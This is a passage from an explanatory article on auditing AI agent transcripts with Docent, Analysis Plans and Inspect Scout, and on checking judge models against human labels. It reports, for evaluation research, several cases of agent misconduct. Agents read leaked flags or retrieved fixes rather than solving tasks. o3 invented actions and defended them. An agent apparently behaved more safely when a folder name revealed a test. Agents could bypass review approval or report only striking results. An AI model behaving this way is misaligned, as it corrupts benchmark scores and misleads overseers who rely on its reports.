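This means that $M^e = C + kN$ for some whole number $k$. According to the prompt, $M^e$ was not much larger than $N$, so $k$ had to be small and the agent could try a few values. For example, if $e = 3$, $N = 33$ and $C = 31$, then $k = 1$ gives 64, whose cube root is 4. GPT-4o did not write the equation this way on its own, but it did so correctly when the researchers asked it to rewrite the formula.

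Other hints revealed more. The researchers learned about the unused disk space by searching the web, so the agent's success after that hint is weak evidence that it would have found the flag alone. A single success after a hint could also be luck. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time, and might then succeed on the sixth without help.

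The people did a lot of the work in this investigation. Docent's clusters pointed them to the missing programs, but they chose the follow-up question, repaired the setup, found the broken tasks and thought of the hints.

### Shortcuts, refusals and invented actions

Meng and colleagues searched for "unintended shortcuts" on Cybench, a harder set of security exercises, and found one immediately. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was supposed to attack a blogging service by planting false data in its cache. Instead it read the flag in a configuration file, which the version of the benchmark they used had accidentally exposed. When they removed the flag from what the agent saw in that file and reran the exercise, the agent failed all ten attempts, which is good evidence that the original success depended on the leak.

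A search on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents help with harmful requests, found runs in which the agent tried to open files that didn't exist. The error message included a folder name containing "harmful_tools", and one agent refused to plagiarise a short story after receiving it. When the researchers shortened the folder name to "tools", the agent no longer refused, so the original name may have revealed that it was in a test. A model could therefore get a better safety score just by noticing such names. However, the researchers describe only one case, and the agent might have agreed on a second try even with the original name.

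Searches can also uncover unexpected behaviour. Meng and colleagues asked Docent whether GPT-4o had ever done anything completely irrelevant on InterCode. Docent returned ten examples in which the agent had got stuck and begun to write gibberish, including a passage about "chestnut facts". Another search, of airline customer-service tasks, found two cases in which Claude had broken the rules on compensation. In one, it offered a customer a $100 voucher because his wife had died, although the rules allowed vouchers only for customers who complained and asked for compensation.

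In April 2025, Transluce used Docent to study a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which often claimed to have taken actions it couldn't take. In one conversation, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT, although it had no tool for running code. When users challenged such claims, it often invented further details to defend them.

People and AI investigator agents produced more than 1,000 conversations with o3. Investigator agents are language models that talk to another model to bring out a particular behaviour. The people asked o3 their own questions and followed up on suspicious answers, while the agents automated the search for more examples. Transluce then used Docent to find patterns across all the conversations.

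Invented actions are well suited to this kind of analysis because a judge model can check o3's claim that it ran a program against the tool calls in the transcript. If there are none, the claim is false. But the prompters and agents were trying to provoke the behaviour, so we can't infer from its frequency in these conversations how often o3 misled ordinary users.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contained false positives, so users had to check the passages behind a result before relying on it.

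### From a loose description to a rubric

The results of all these searches depended on the query's wording. For users who don't know exactly what they are looking for, Transluce's *Search and Clustering* suggests starting with a general query, such as "cases of cheating", and refining it after reading the first results. Docent's rubric refinement assistant helped users do this.

Transluce's *Rubric Refinement* gives several reasons why people need help refining a rubric. Judge models take a rubric literally and apply it inconsistently, and they may give too much weight to a phrase that its writer hardly thought about. Some cases are unclear even to people, and it is hard to describe a behaviour in detail before seeing examples of it. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) notes that people also disagree about what counts as sycophancy, roughly a model's habit of telling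 users what they want to hear.

The user types a loose description and clicks "Guided Search". The assistant samples transcripts from her collection and drafts a rubric, which appears in the left panel with a step-by-step decision procedure. In a chat in the right panel, the assistant explains how it interpreted her description and asks about edge cases. It updates the rubric as she answers. When she is satisfied, she runs the rubric on the whole collection.

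By default, the judge model labels each run "match" or "no match" and explains its decision, with links to the passages it relied on. The user can change these labels, for example to distinguish three kinds of cheating. Docent's *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors* suggests spot-checking the results before turning them into charts, such as one that compares how often different models cheat.

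If the judge model misjudges some runs, the user can mark her disagreements, and the assistant proposes a new wording to account for them. She can also start from her earlier labels. The assistant looks for the pattern behind them, but because they may be inconsistent, it proposes a rubric that fits what she means now.

### Defining "cheating" in two rounds

This example is invented, but it uses the kinds of runs that Meng and colleagues studied. A researcher has several hundred successful capture-the-flag runs and wants to know which successes to discount. She types "cases where the agent cheats".

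In the first round, the assistant samples some transcripts and drafts a rule: a run matches if the agent finds the flag in a file instead of solving the challenge. It then asks whether a failed attempt to cheat should count. The researcher wants to know which scores to trust, so she answers that a run doesn't count if the agent went on to solve the task properly. She would probably count failed attempts if she were studying the agent's honesty. The assistant adds her answer to the rubric, and she runs it.

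She reads some of the results and disagrees with two. In one run, the agent searched every file for the flag, which is the intended solution to that task. In another, the agent submitted a flag without doing any work, apparently because it had memorized the solution from its training data. The judge model let this pass because the agent hadn't opened any files.

**Round two.** She marks both verdicts as wrong and adds a short comment to each. The assistant rewrites the rule as a procedure:

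1. Find the point at which the agent first had the flag.
2. Check whether the intended solution allows the agent to get it this way.
3. If not, mark the run as a match when the flag came from material that the agent wasn't supposed to have, or from memory.

| What the agent did | Round one | Researcher | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the flag in a configuration file that somebody had exposed by accident | Match | Match | Match |
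| Searched all files for the flag, as the task intended | Match | No match | No match |
| Submitted a flag from memory | No match | Match | Match |
| Tried to open the solution, failed, then solved the task | No match | No match | No match |

The new procedure also raises the question of whether it is fair for the agent to decode half the flag and guess the rest because the letters form a familiar phrase. The researcher decides that it is, since human players do the same, and the assistant adds an exception.

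If the first version of a rubric for dishonesty matches 30 runs and the second matches 24, the count is lower because the rubric changed, not because the agent became more honest. Docent stores the rubric version with each result, so a colleague can tell that the two counts measure different things.

### Recognising a behaviour before defining it

Refinement works well because people can often recognise a behaviour before they can define it. The researcher in the example probably wouldn't have thought of remembered flags when she typed her first description, but she could judge one when she read it. Once she has read a run, she can easily mark a verdict as wrong. The assistant does most of the harder work of finding a rule that fits all her verdicts.

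*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but requires even less from the user. The user comments freely on what an agent did, for example that it shouldn't click a disabled button again, and the method turns these comments into metrics. With Docent, the user needs at least a rough concept to start from.

Transluce also gives finished rubrics to investigator agents, which learn to find situations that produce the behaviour a rubric describes. Schwettmann suggests that experts could review rubrics in sensitive areas that need good standards. An expert who corrects a rubric can therefore improve both the count of past cases and the search for new ones.

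But the assistant can only learn from the cases it sees. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, a random sample of 20 transcripts will contain no cheating about 82% of the time. The assistant then has to draft the rubric from a language model's general idea of cheating, and its questions may miss the strange cases that matter most in this collection.

The user's corrections have a similar gap. She will naturally open the runs that the judge model marked as matches, where false positives are easy to notice. She would have found the remembered flag only by reading a run marked "no match", and there may be hundreds of those. Her corrections can therefore make the rubric stricter about what counts as a match while it continues to miss the same cases. To find out how often it misses them, she has to compare the judge model's labels with human labels on runs that she didn't choose for looking suspicious.

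### Transluce stops recommending refinement

By mid-2026, Transluce no longer recommended rubric refinement or search and clustering as primary workflows. It now advises against writing rubrics by hand and instead directs users to a plugin that lets a user's own coding agent write an Analysis Plan for the user to review. The older features remain documented for people with existing rubrics and saved searches.

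Transluce names the replacement but doesn't say why it retired refinement. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) gives a reason for developing the new format, but that reason concerns coding agents rather than the refinement chat. The agents make subtle mistakes when they analyse data, and people have trouble finding these in long logs.

In an earlier version of its documentation, Transluce recommended using the two approaches together. It suggested reading an agent's report and then refining a rubric, to turn the report's insights into a judge that could run on the whole collection.

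The new design also changes how a person corrects a definition. In the first design, the rubric and the chat about it are side by side on one screen during refinement. Transluce promised in its retirement note that users would be able to edit the steps of an Analysis Plan directly, but according to its later documentation, the plan is read-only in the browser. To change the definition of cheating in the new design, the researcher has to go back to her coding agent or edit the script herself.

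## Docent's Analysis Plans: the agent writes the analysis and the person reviews it

A researcher who asks a coding agent how often an AI system cheated will probably get a clear answer, with a percentage and a few striking examples, but it may be wrong. According to Transluce, coding agents sometimes parse data incorrectly, make unjustified assumptions, or pick examples that support a misleading story. A report based on any of these mistakes looks just like a correct one. The researcher could find them in the agent's log, but it runs to hundreds of lines, and a decision such as leaving out a third of the runs may appear in only one of them.

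Often there is too much material for her to read the transcripts herself. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it had over a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents".

In June 2026, Transluce released the Analysis Plan to address this problem. The coding agent writes its analysis as a program made of a few kinds of steps, and Docent displays each step in the browser with its inputs, prompt and results. The researcher reviews these steps instead of the log. She also reviews the definition of cheating there, whereas previously she would have worked it out in the rubric refinement chat.

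### From a question to a plan

The researcher works in Claude Code or Codex with Transluce's Docent plugin, which includes an agent skill that explains how to write Analysis Plans. For other editors, Transluce's *Installation* suggests pasting the skill's text into the prompt.

The coding agent also does the first step, importing the researcher's logs into Docent. According to Transluce, it examines the files, works out their format and writes a Python script that maps each field to one of Docent's. A mistake in this mapping affects everything that follows. If the script records finished runs as solved, every later search for successful runs will include failures, even though the plan will look correct. The researcher can catch this by comparing the success rate in Docent with the one her benchmark reported.

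The logs normally go to Transluce's servers, because Transluce does not generally support running Docent elsewhere. Companies with sensitive data can ask for a separate arrangement.

The researcher then types a question, such as why a model fails on a certain task, and the agent writes a second script. This one builds the plan from query steps, reading steps and notes:

- A *query step* selects, filters, groups or counts data. It uses a read-only form of SQL, the standard language for databases, so it can't change anything. The same query on the same data gives the same table.
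- A *reading step* sends data from a query to a language model with a prompt, and gets back text or a structured verdict.
- A *note* gives context, for example by explaining the behaviour that a rubric measures.

When the agent runs the script, each command registers a step and returns a placeholder for its result. If the agent uses one step's placeholder in another step, Docent records that the second depends on the first. These links form a dependency graph, which the script submits when it ends or needs a result. Docent then works out the order, runs the steps and returns the results to the script. Because no reading step starts until the script submits the graph, the researcher can look at the plan before a language model reads any transcripts.

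### How 100 transcripts become 101 calls

In Transluce's main example, the agent looks for common mistakes in 100 transcripts. The plan has four steps:

| Step | What happens | Rows in the result | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | A query picks 100 transcripts | 100 | 0 |
| Summarise | GPT-5.4 mini describes any mistakes in each transcript in one or two sentences | 100 | 100 |
| Gather | A query collects all the summaries into one list | 1 | 0 |
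| Cluster | GPT-5.5 sorts the summaries into 5 to 10 categories | 1 | 1 |

The number of calls follows from one rule. Each row of a query's table becomes one call to the language model. The selection has 100 rows, so there are 100 calls for summaries. The gathering query puts all the summaries into a single row, so the clustering model reads them together in one call. For a plan with reading steps $r$, each of which receives $n_r$ rows, the total is

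$$C = \sum_r n_r = 100 + 1 = 101.$$

A small change to a query can therefore change the whole analysis. If the agent gathered the summaries by task and there were 20 tasks, the clustering step would make 20 calls, one for each task's summaries. The researcher would get 20 separate lists of categories, which she could use to repair individual tasks but not to learn what usually goes wrong across them.

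The example uses a smaller model for the many summaries and a larger one, GPT-5.5, for the single clustering call. This saves money, but GPT-5.5 never receives the transcripts, so it can't find a mistake that the smaller model overlooks.

The clustering step also doesn't count reliably, since a language model may make mistakes when it sorts 100 items at once. The agent can have the script fetch the category names and then add a reading step that must assign each summary to one of them. A query can then count the assignments exactly. This takes another 100 calls, but the researcher can check each assignment separately.

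### What repeats after an edit

Researchers rarely get a prompt right the first time, so they run these scripts repeatedly. Docent saves the result of every step and reuses it if the step's inputs and configuration haven't changed. In the example, the number of new calls depends on where the edit comes:

| Change to the script | New summary calls | New clustering calls | Other new calls |
|---|---|---|---|
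| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit the clustering prompt | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Edit the summary prompt | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Add a step that assigns each summary to a category | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the researcher wants broader categories, she can change the clustering prompt and pay for one call. If she wants the summaries to leave out harmless mistakes, the smaller model has to read all 100 transcripts again, and the clustering call has to be repeated on the new summaries. Testing the summary prompt on a handful of transcripts therefore makes sense before running it on thousands.

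The saved results also mean that rerunning an unchanged script returns the first run's answers, so it doesn't test whether the judge model would give the same verdicts on a second reading. To test that, the researcher has to make the model read the transcripts again.

### What the model reads and what it can cite

A reading step can use a piece of text, the output of an earlier reading, all or part of a transcript, or a complete run, which may include several transcripts if several agents worked together.

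By default, the judge model receives all the messages but no metadata, such as the run's score or the difficulty of the task. Transluce's *Reading Steps* explains how the coding agent can include chosen fields. Leaving out the score is often sensible, since including it may make the judge model more likely to find mistakes in failed runs. But some questions require metadata. To decide whether an agent found the flag in the intended way, the judge model needs the intended solution, and if this is stored in the metadata, someone has to include that field.

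For long transcripts, the query can select only some of the messages, such as the last five or the three on either side of the first error. Shorter excerpts cost less and may help the model by removing irrelevant text, but they can leave out evidence. A judge model that reads only the end of a run will miss that the agent copied its solution at the beginning. If the query requests messages that don't exist, it produces no error and the model receives a shorter excerpt.

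The agent also proposes the form of the answer, for example "match" or "no match" with an explanation. It can require citations in the explanation, so the researcher can go from a claim to the passage it cites. Messages in an excerpt keep their original numbers, so a citation still leads to the right place in the full transcript.

A step can cite only the input it received, as Transluce warned when the format was still called a reading plan. In the example above, the clustering model can cite the summaries but not the transcripts. A researcher who doubts a category called "ignored error messages" has to open one of its summaries and then follow that summary's citation to the transcript. This works only if the agent asked for citations in both steps.

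Tracing a claim back to its source passage works well for catching claims that are too strong, because the reviewer can see that the passage doesn't support them. It doesn't help her find omissions. If a summary doesn't mention that the agent deleted a test, nothing in the later steps will lead her to the passage where that happened.

### Looking for cheating on SWE-rebench

Transluce demonstrated the design on SWE-rebench, a benchmark that measures how many recent GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program) an agent can resolve. Agents can cheat on such benchmarks by writing code that works only for the tests, falsely claiming success, or copying a solution left in the environment.

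The plan for this was even shorter than the one for common mistakes. Claude Code wrote a query for 200 successful runs and a reading step in which GPT-5.5 judged each run against a definition of suspicious behaviour. Transluce reports finding instances of cheating in about 15 minutes. The people involved knew the tool well, so a newcomer would probably take longer, but reading 200 runs by hand would take days.

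A reviewer can check several important choices by reading only the query. It selects only successful runs. This suits a researcher who wants to know how much of a score to trust, but it leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed. The query takes the first 200 runs in order of their IDs. Docent generates these IDs at random, so this is effectively a random sample that stays the same every time. Sorting by date would have selected the oldest runs, which might all come from one early version of an agent. A sample of 200 can still miss rare forms of cheating.

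False positives are a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. If 4 of the 200 runs involved cheating, and the judge model flagged all 4 plus 5% of the honest runs, the researcher would have about 14 flagged runs, 10 of them honest. Rates this low occur in practice. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, judge models found severe overselling, such as declaring an incomplete task done, in 1.8% of 4,788 public transcripts. The flagged runs in such a study are worth reading, but their number isn't a good estimate of how often agents cheat until somebody has read them.

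Estimates also vary with the definition, the model and the test environment. NIST, the US standards institute, searched runs on SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks, for cases where a model had looked up a newer version of the code. It found two cases in attempts by OpenAI's o3 at 498 tasks and none for the other models it tested, including GPT-5. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used an agent to audit runs on the harder SWE-bench Pro and found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful runs.

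When Cursor then blocked the agent's access to the code's history and restricted its internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the audit was right, the model had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks ($0.63 \times 87.1$), but its score fell by only 14 points. So it could apparently solve most of those tasks without retrieving the fix, unless the audit flagged many runs by mistake.

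An Analysis Plan can't include this kind of test because, unlike Docent's first version, it has no step that runs the agent again. A researcher can use a plan to find runs in which an agent read the solution, but she has to rerun the agent outside the plan to find out whether it needed the solution.

### Why a newer model scored lower on Terminal-Bench

Transluce's other main example compares two OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex, although both used the same scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab on a recruitment site, GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower because it ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex. The instructions didn't mention a time limit, so neither model could plan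 for one.

Whether the time-outs explain the whole difference depends on how the models did when they finished. If a run that times out always counts as a failure, a model's score is

$$s = (1 - t)\,p,$$

where $t$ is the share of runs that time out and $p$ is the success rate among the rest. The difference between the two scores is then

$$0.71\,p_{\text{GPT-5}} - 0.51\,p_{\text{GPT-5.1}} = 0.065.$$

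If GPT-5 Codex and GPT-5.1 Codex had equal success rates on finished runs, both rates would have to be 32.5%. If GPT-5 Codex's rate was higher than that, GPT-5.1 Codex's must have been higher still. For example, if GPT-5 Codex solved 60% of the tasks it finished, GPT-5.1 Codex solved about 71%.

This supports Transluce's conclusion that the problem was time-outs, "not performance", but doesn't prove it. The runs that finish in time are probably on easier tasks, so a high success rate among them may not carry over to the rest. A model can also run out of time because it is stuck, in which case more time wouldn't help. The most direct test would be to give both models a longer time limit. If the gap disappeared, that would mean the older model's advantage was speed.

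The count of time-outs is probably the most reliable part of the analysis, because if the logs record why each run ended, a query can count them exactly without relying on a language model's judgement. Finding out why a model was slow is harder, and a reading step can find the cause only if the transcript contains evidence of it. Transluce warns that language models are more likely to invent an answer when a question depends on missing information. For example, a judge model may attribute a delay to the agent's slow planning when the cause was an overloaded server and the messages contain no evidence of it.

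Transluce also warns that a language model asked to compare two runs will probably report a difference even if there isn't a valid one. It recommends using such comparisons to propose hypotheses, not to validate them. To test whether a new model explores fewer files before it starts to write code, the agent should have a judge model measure exploration in each transcript separately, and the researcher should look at the resulting chart. Measuring each transcript separately also makes it easier to keep the identity of the model that produced it out of the judge's input, since Docent leaves out the metadata by default.

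Transluce's sample request for this kind of investigation does include comparisons, though. The agent identifies tasks on which the new model did worse, and a judge model then compares a failed run of the new model with successful runs of the old one. Even the choice of tasks can mislead. If two equally good models each make five attempts at a task they solve half the time, the newer one will score lower by chance in about 38% of cases. A judge model asked to explain the difference will then cite real passages from both runs to explain a result that was due to chance.

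The judge model must also assess whether avoiding the failures "was material to the result" in the successful runs. This gives it a reason to reject irrelevant differences, but it is still the same kind of judgement. A stricter check would count how often the supposed cause appears across all of each model's runs, including those on tasks where the new model did better.

### Reviewing a plan in the browser

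For each reading step, Docent shows a one-line summary, the full prompt with labelled placeholders for the data, and a table with one result per row. The researcher can click on a result to read it in full and move through the others with the arrow keys. The required answer format and the input details are each hidden behind a click, so a hurried researcher might never look at them.

She can't sort or filter a results table herself. To see the most suspicious runs first, she has to ask the coding agent to change a query. The agent can add this query at the end of the plan, where it needs no new model calls, but she still has to leave the page and type a request for something that takes one click in a spreadsheet.

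The agent's choices also determine how easily she can trace a result. If the agent's query includes a column of IDs, Docent turns them into links that open the transcripts next to the plan. Without that column, a table of average scores by model may be correct but give her no way to open the runs behind an average. She can avoid this by asking the agent to include the IDs from the start.

A query returns at most 10,000 rows, so a plan for 12,000 runs will miss some unless the agent fetches them in parts. A reviewer can notice this by comparing the number of rows with the size of the collection. Queries also work on only one collection at a time, so a researcher who has stored two models' runs in separate collections has to export and combine them herself, without the record that a plan provides.

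Correcting the work is also indirect, because the plan is read-only. If the researcher notices that the prompt counts any internet use as cheating, although the benchmark allows agents to read documentation, she can't fix the prompt on the page. By contrast, users of Ultraplan, a Claude Code planning feature that Anthropic released as a preview in April 2026, can comment on individual sections of a plan in the browser.

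One advantage of the read-only view is that all changes go through the script, so the prompt on the screen is the prompt that the judge model received. If people could change the browser version separately, a colleague who ran the script later might get different results without knowing why.

### What approval protects

Docent can hold a plan's reading steps until the researcher approves them, one at a time or all together. Query steps run without approval, which is mostly harmless because queries can't change the data. This also helps her review the plan, because she can look at the selected runs before letting a model read them.

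An account setting determines whether reading steps wait for the researcher's approval. But the coding agent writes the script, and it can override this setting for any plan by setting one option to true, which makes the readings start immediately. The researcher can tell the agent not to do this, but then the safeguard depends on the agent following her instructions.

Transluce also recommends turning on the coding agent's own automatic mode, so that it doesn't ask permission to run each script. Approval in Docent is separate and still works in that mode. But if both are automatic, the researcher can receive the report without having looked at the analysis. Transluce has removed from its sample requests a line instructing the agent to accept its plan automatically.

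What she loses with automatic approval depends on the kind of mistake:

| Mistake | Where the researcher could notice it |
|---|---|
| The query selects the wrong runs | In the query and its table, before the readings start |
| The prompt defines cheating too broadly | In the prompt, before the readings start |
| The judge model lacks information it needs | In the details of the input, before the readings start |
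| The judge model misreads a run | In the results, if she follows the citation |
| The agent's code drops some results between two steps | In the script |
| The upload script confuses two fields | In that script, or by comparing Docent's data with the original logs |
| The agent's report exaggerates | By comparing the report with the full table of results |

Approval can prevent mistakes in the query, prompt or input from wasting time and money. A careless prompt could be expensive to run on 10,000 long transcripts, but would waste little on 100 short ones with a cheap model.

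Approving a plan can't prevent a judge model from misreading a run, because no readings exist yet when the researcher approves it. The researcher can also easily miss the code between two steps. When a script fetches results partway through, it receives them as ordinary data and can do anything with them before it creates the next step. If it drops every run with a long explanation, the later steps will look complete even though those runs are missing. Such a script also submits its plan in parts, so the researcher can't review the whole analysis at the start.

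Approval also makes the researcher judge the method before she knows the result. Someone who has already read that 12% of runs involved cheating may find the definition of cheating behind that figure more reasonable than she would have beforehand, especially if she expected a similar figure. Approving each plan also makes her aware of each attempt. With automatic approval, an agent could try five definitions of cheating and report only the one with the most striking result. The researcher could read that plan carefully and find nothing wrong without thinking to ask about the other four.

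All this assumes that she reads what she approves. Docent's "Approve All" button is useful when a plan has ten similar steps, but after several good plans in a row she may start clicking it out of habit. To measure how much the review helps, researchers could plant mistakes in a set of analyses, give some people the plans and others the agent's logs, and compare how many mistakes each group found and how long they took.

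Some evidence from programming suggests that reviewing a plan before work starts is useful even when no person does the review. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that examines every plan Google's coding agent Jules would carry out without human review. Google reports 9.5% fewer failed tasks. If this is a relative reduction, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%, which is a modest gain for a small delay.

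A second agent could check an Analysis Plan for missing IDs, a truncated sample or a prompt that assumes its own conclusion. It would help less in deciding what should count as cheating, because that depends on how the researcher wants to use the number. Failed analyses are also harder to recognise than failed programming tasks, so it would be difficult to tell whether the second agent had improved anything.

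Automatic approval is reasonable for a quick exploration if the researcher treats the results as leads. If she plans to publish a rate of cheating or withdraw a benchmark score, she should read the query and the prompt before the full analysis starts, and afterwards open some of the runs the judge model cleared as well as those it flagged.

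## Checking a judge model against human labels

A researcher who reads a few flagged runs and a few cleared ones will probably find that the judge model got some wrong, but she won't know how common these errors are. To find out, she has to read a larger sample, record her own verdict on each run as a *label*, and compare her labels with the model's verdicts. This matters most for rare behaviours, where false alarms can easily outnumber real cases.

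### Scanners in Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout is an open-source transcript analysis tool that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes its *scanners* as functions that take part of a transcript and return a result, such as whether the agent refused the task. A model-based scanner sends the transcript to a judge model with a question. A pattern-based scanner searches for fixed text, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* gives the example of searching the agent's messages for "password", "secret" and "token". Pattern-based scanners are cheap to run and always give the same result, but they miss anything the agent phrases differently.

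The researcher, or her coding agent, writes the scanner as a short Python file. She might try it on 10 transcripts first and open the results in Scout's viewer, where each verdict comes with an explanation and links to the messages it cites. She then rewrites the question and tries a larger batch.

She can also label transcripts in the viewer to create a *validation set*, which Scout compares with each new scan. According to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, the viewer reports precision (the share of flagged runs that really match), recall (the share of real matches that the scanner flagged), and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. It also reports balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to runs that match and runs that don't. Meridian Labs' *Validation* describes a validation set as "a rough heuristic" for how changes to a prompt affect the results. Measuring how often a behaviour occurs requires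 more care.

### Seven steps and a refusal scanner

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe UK AISI's full procedure, using a scanner for refusals as the example:

1. **Define the purpose.** A model had done unexpectedly badly on the Cybench security exercises, and they wanted to know whether they could trust the result.
2. **Prepare the data.** They removed incomplete runs and built a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models.
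3. **Explore the transcripts.** In some low-scoring runs, the agent had declined important steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found a few cases but missed refusals with other wording.
4. **Refine the question.** The general doubt about the result became a question about refusals, with signals to look for, such as an agent that drifts off to unrelated activities.
5. **Develop the scanner.** A judge model sorted each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to a persistent one. In early trials it sometimes carried on with the security exercise instead of grading it, so they changed the prompt.
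6. **Validate the scanner.** They compared its verdicts with human labels.
7. **Use the results.** They could now rerun the refused tasks, or test whether some tasks provoke more refusals than others.

For the sixth step, Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing the validation set after a first scan, so that it includes runs from every category the scanner uses, unclear cases, and runs the scanner didn't flag, to catch cases it missed. One careful reader is enough for an objective question, but a subjective question needs several because readers will often disagree.

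In the example, a researcher labelled the runs by hand, and the scanner achieved an F1 of 0.998. This score is impressive but hard to interpret. Dubois and colleagues say they validated GPT-5 but report the score for Anthropic's Sonnet 4. They also used the validation results to improve their definition of an indirect refusal, then tested the new version on the same set. A scanner tends to do well on cases used to correct it, so a fair test of the final version needs newly labelled runs.

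Changing the judge model also calls for a new validation, because models interpret the same rubric differently. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) uses Scout and the seven steps to find answers that don't follow from the model's stated reasoning, and reports that the choice among three judge models mattered.

### NIST's advice on finding cheating

After searching for cheating in its own evaluations, CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI systems, suggests starting with "overzealous" judge models that flag too much. The first rubric might flag every internet search, for example. People then read the flagged runs and narrow the rubric. Starting broad makes sense because people seldom read the runs that a judge model clears.

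CAISI also runs several judge models on the same transcripts. During development, their disagreements show where the rubric is unclear. In the final system, combining their verdicts reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that all the models make.

Judge models also need facts about the task. CAISI's judge models had trouble determining from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI added the outcome to their input. Docent leaves it out by default. On capture-the-flag exercises, giving judge models the intended solution made them much more reliable, because flags are hidden in so many different places that a legitimate solution can look like a shortcut.

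Some false positives came from the task's rules. One prompt barred agents from looking up any more information about a software vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download the program's source code. After CAISI rewrote such rules, its judge models produced fewer false positives. CAISI doesn't publish figures for any of these improvements, so they are best read as practical experience.

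Two of its suggestions make the person's work easier. Judge models should return message numbers so that she can go straight to the evidence, and evaluators should save her labels and use them to test later versions of the rubric.

### Labels in Docent

Docent stores labels in *label sets*. The researcher defines the fields, such as "match" or "no match" and an explanation with citations, and Docent rejects labels that don't fit them. Transluce's *Labeling Agent Runs* recommends label sets for measuring a judge model's performance. A label set follows the same format rules as a rubric's output, so the researcher can give both the same fields and have her coding agent compare the two with a short script. Scout does this comparison automatically.

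Docent lets people label more kinds of things. According to Transluce, a general label can apply to a whole run, one transcript, part of a transcript or the result of a reading step. A label on the transcript records whether the agent cheated, while a label on the reading result can record whether the judge model's explanation was sound, even if its verdict was right.

Coding agents can upload labels with the same functions people use, so the researcher should note in the label set's description who made them. Docent also previews deletions by default instead of carrying them out, which is useful when an agent has access to labels that took a person days to write.

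### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

A judge model can miss a behaviour that is present or flag one that is absent. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of runs with the behaviour that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of runs without the behaviour that the judge does not flag.

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a judge model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and that 93 of 1,000 runs involve cheating. It flags about 75 of the 93 and misses the rest. It also flags about 45 of the 907 honest runs:

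| | Judge model flags | Judge model clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 75 | 18 | 93 |
| Honest | 45 | 862 | 907 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The judge model and the labels agree on 937 runs, or 94%. That sounds excellent, but a judge model that cleared everything would agree on 91%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would occur by chance if both raters kept their overall rates but chose the runs independently:

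$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_e$ is $0.12 \times 0.093 + 0.88 \times 0.907 = 0.81$, so kappa is about 0.67. A judge model that cleared everything would have a kappa of 0.

The right measure depends on what the researcher wants. If she plans to discount individual successes, she needs to know that more than a third of the flagged runs are honest. This matters less for the overall rate, because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether products that language models recommend are in a catalogue. Its judge model made 24 mistakes, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, so they changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

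### Correcting a reported rate

In the illustration, the judge model would report a cheating rate of 12%, although the true rate is 9.3%. If the researcher knows its sensitivity and specificity, she can work backwards. The observed rate $p$ combines correct flags and false alarms. If $\pi$ is the true rate,

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi).$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for $\pi$, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

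$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} \approx 9.3\%.$$

The correction is accurate only if the two error rates are. If the specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same 12% would correspond to a true rate of 2.9%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the judge model does little better than chance.

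A judge model with low sensitivity can make a serious problem look minor. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge model that found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in an AI agent's conversations with customers. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and no false alarms, a reported rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 10%. The judge model flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the formula gives no useful estimate in that case because it returns zero or less.

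The researcher also has to assume that the error rates she measured apply to all the runs she wants to correct. This assumption can easily fail when she compares two models. Suppose both cheat in 20% of runs, but the newer one hides it better, so the judge model's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50. With a specificity of 0.95, the judge will flag 20% of the older model's runs and 14% of the newer one's. Correcting both figures with the older model's error rates would widen the gap from 6 to 8 percentage points. She needs human labels for runs from each model to notice the drop in sensitivity.

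### Why rare behaviours need many labels

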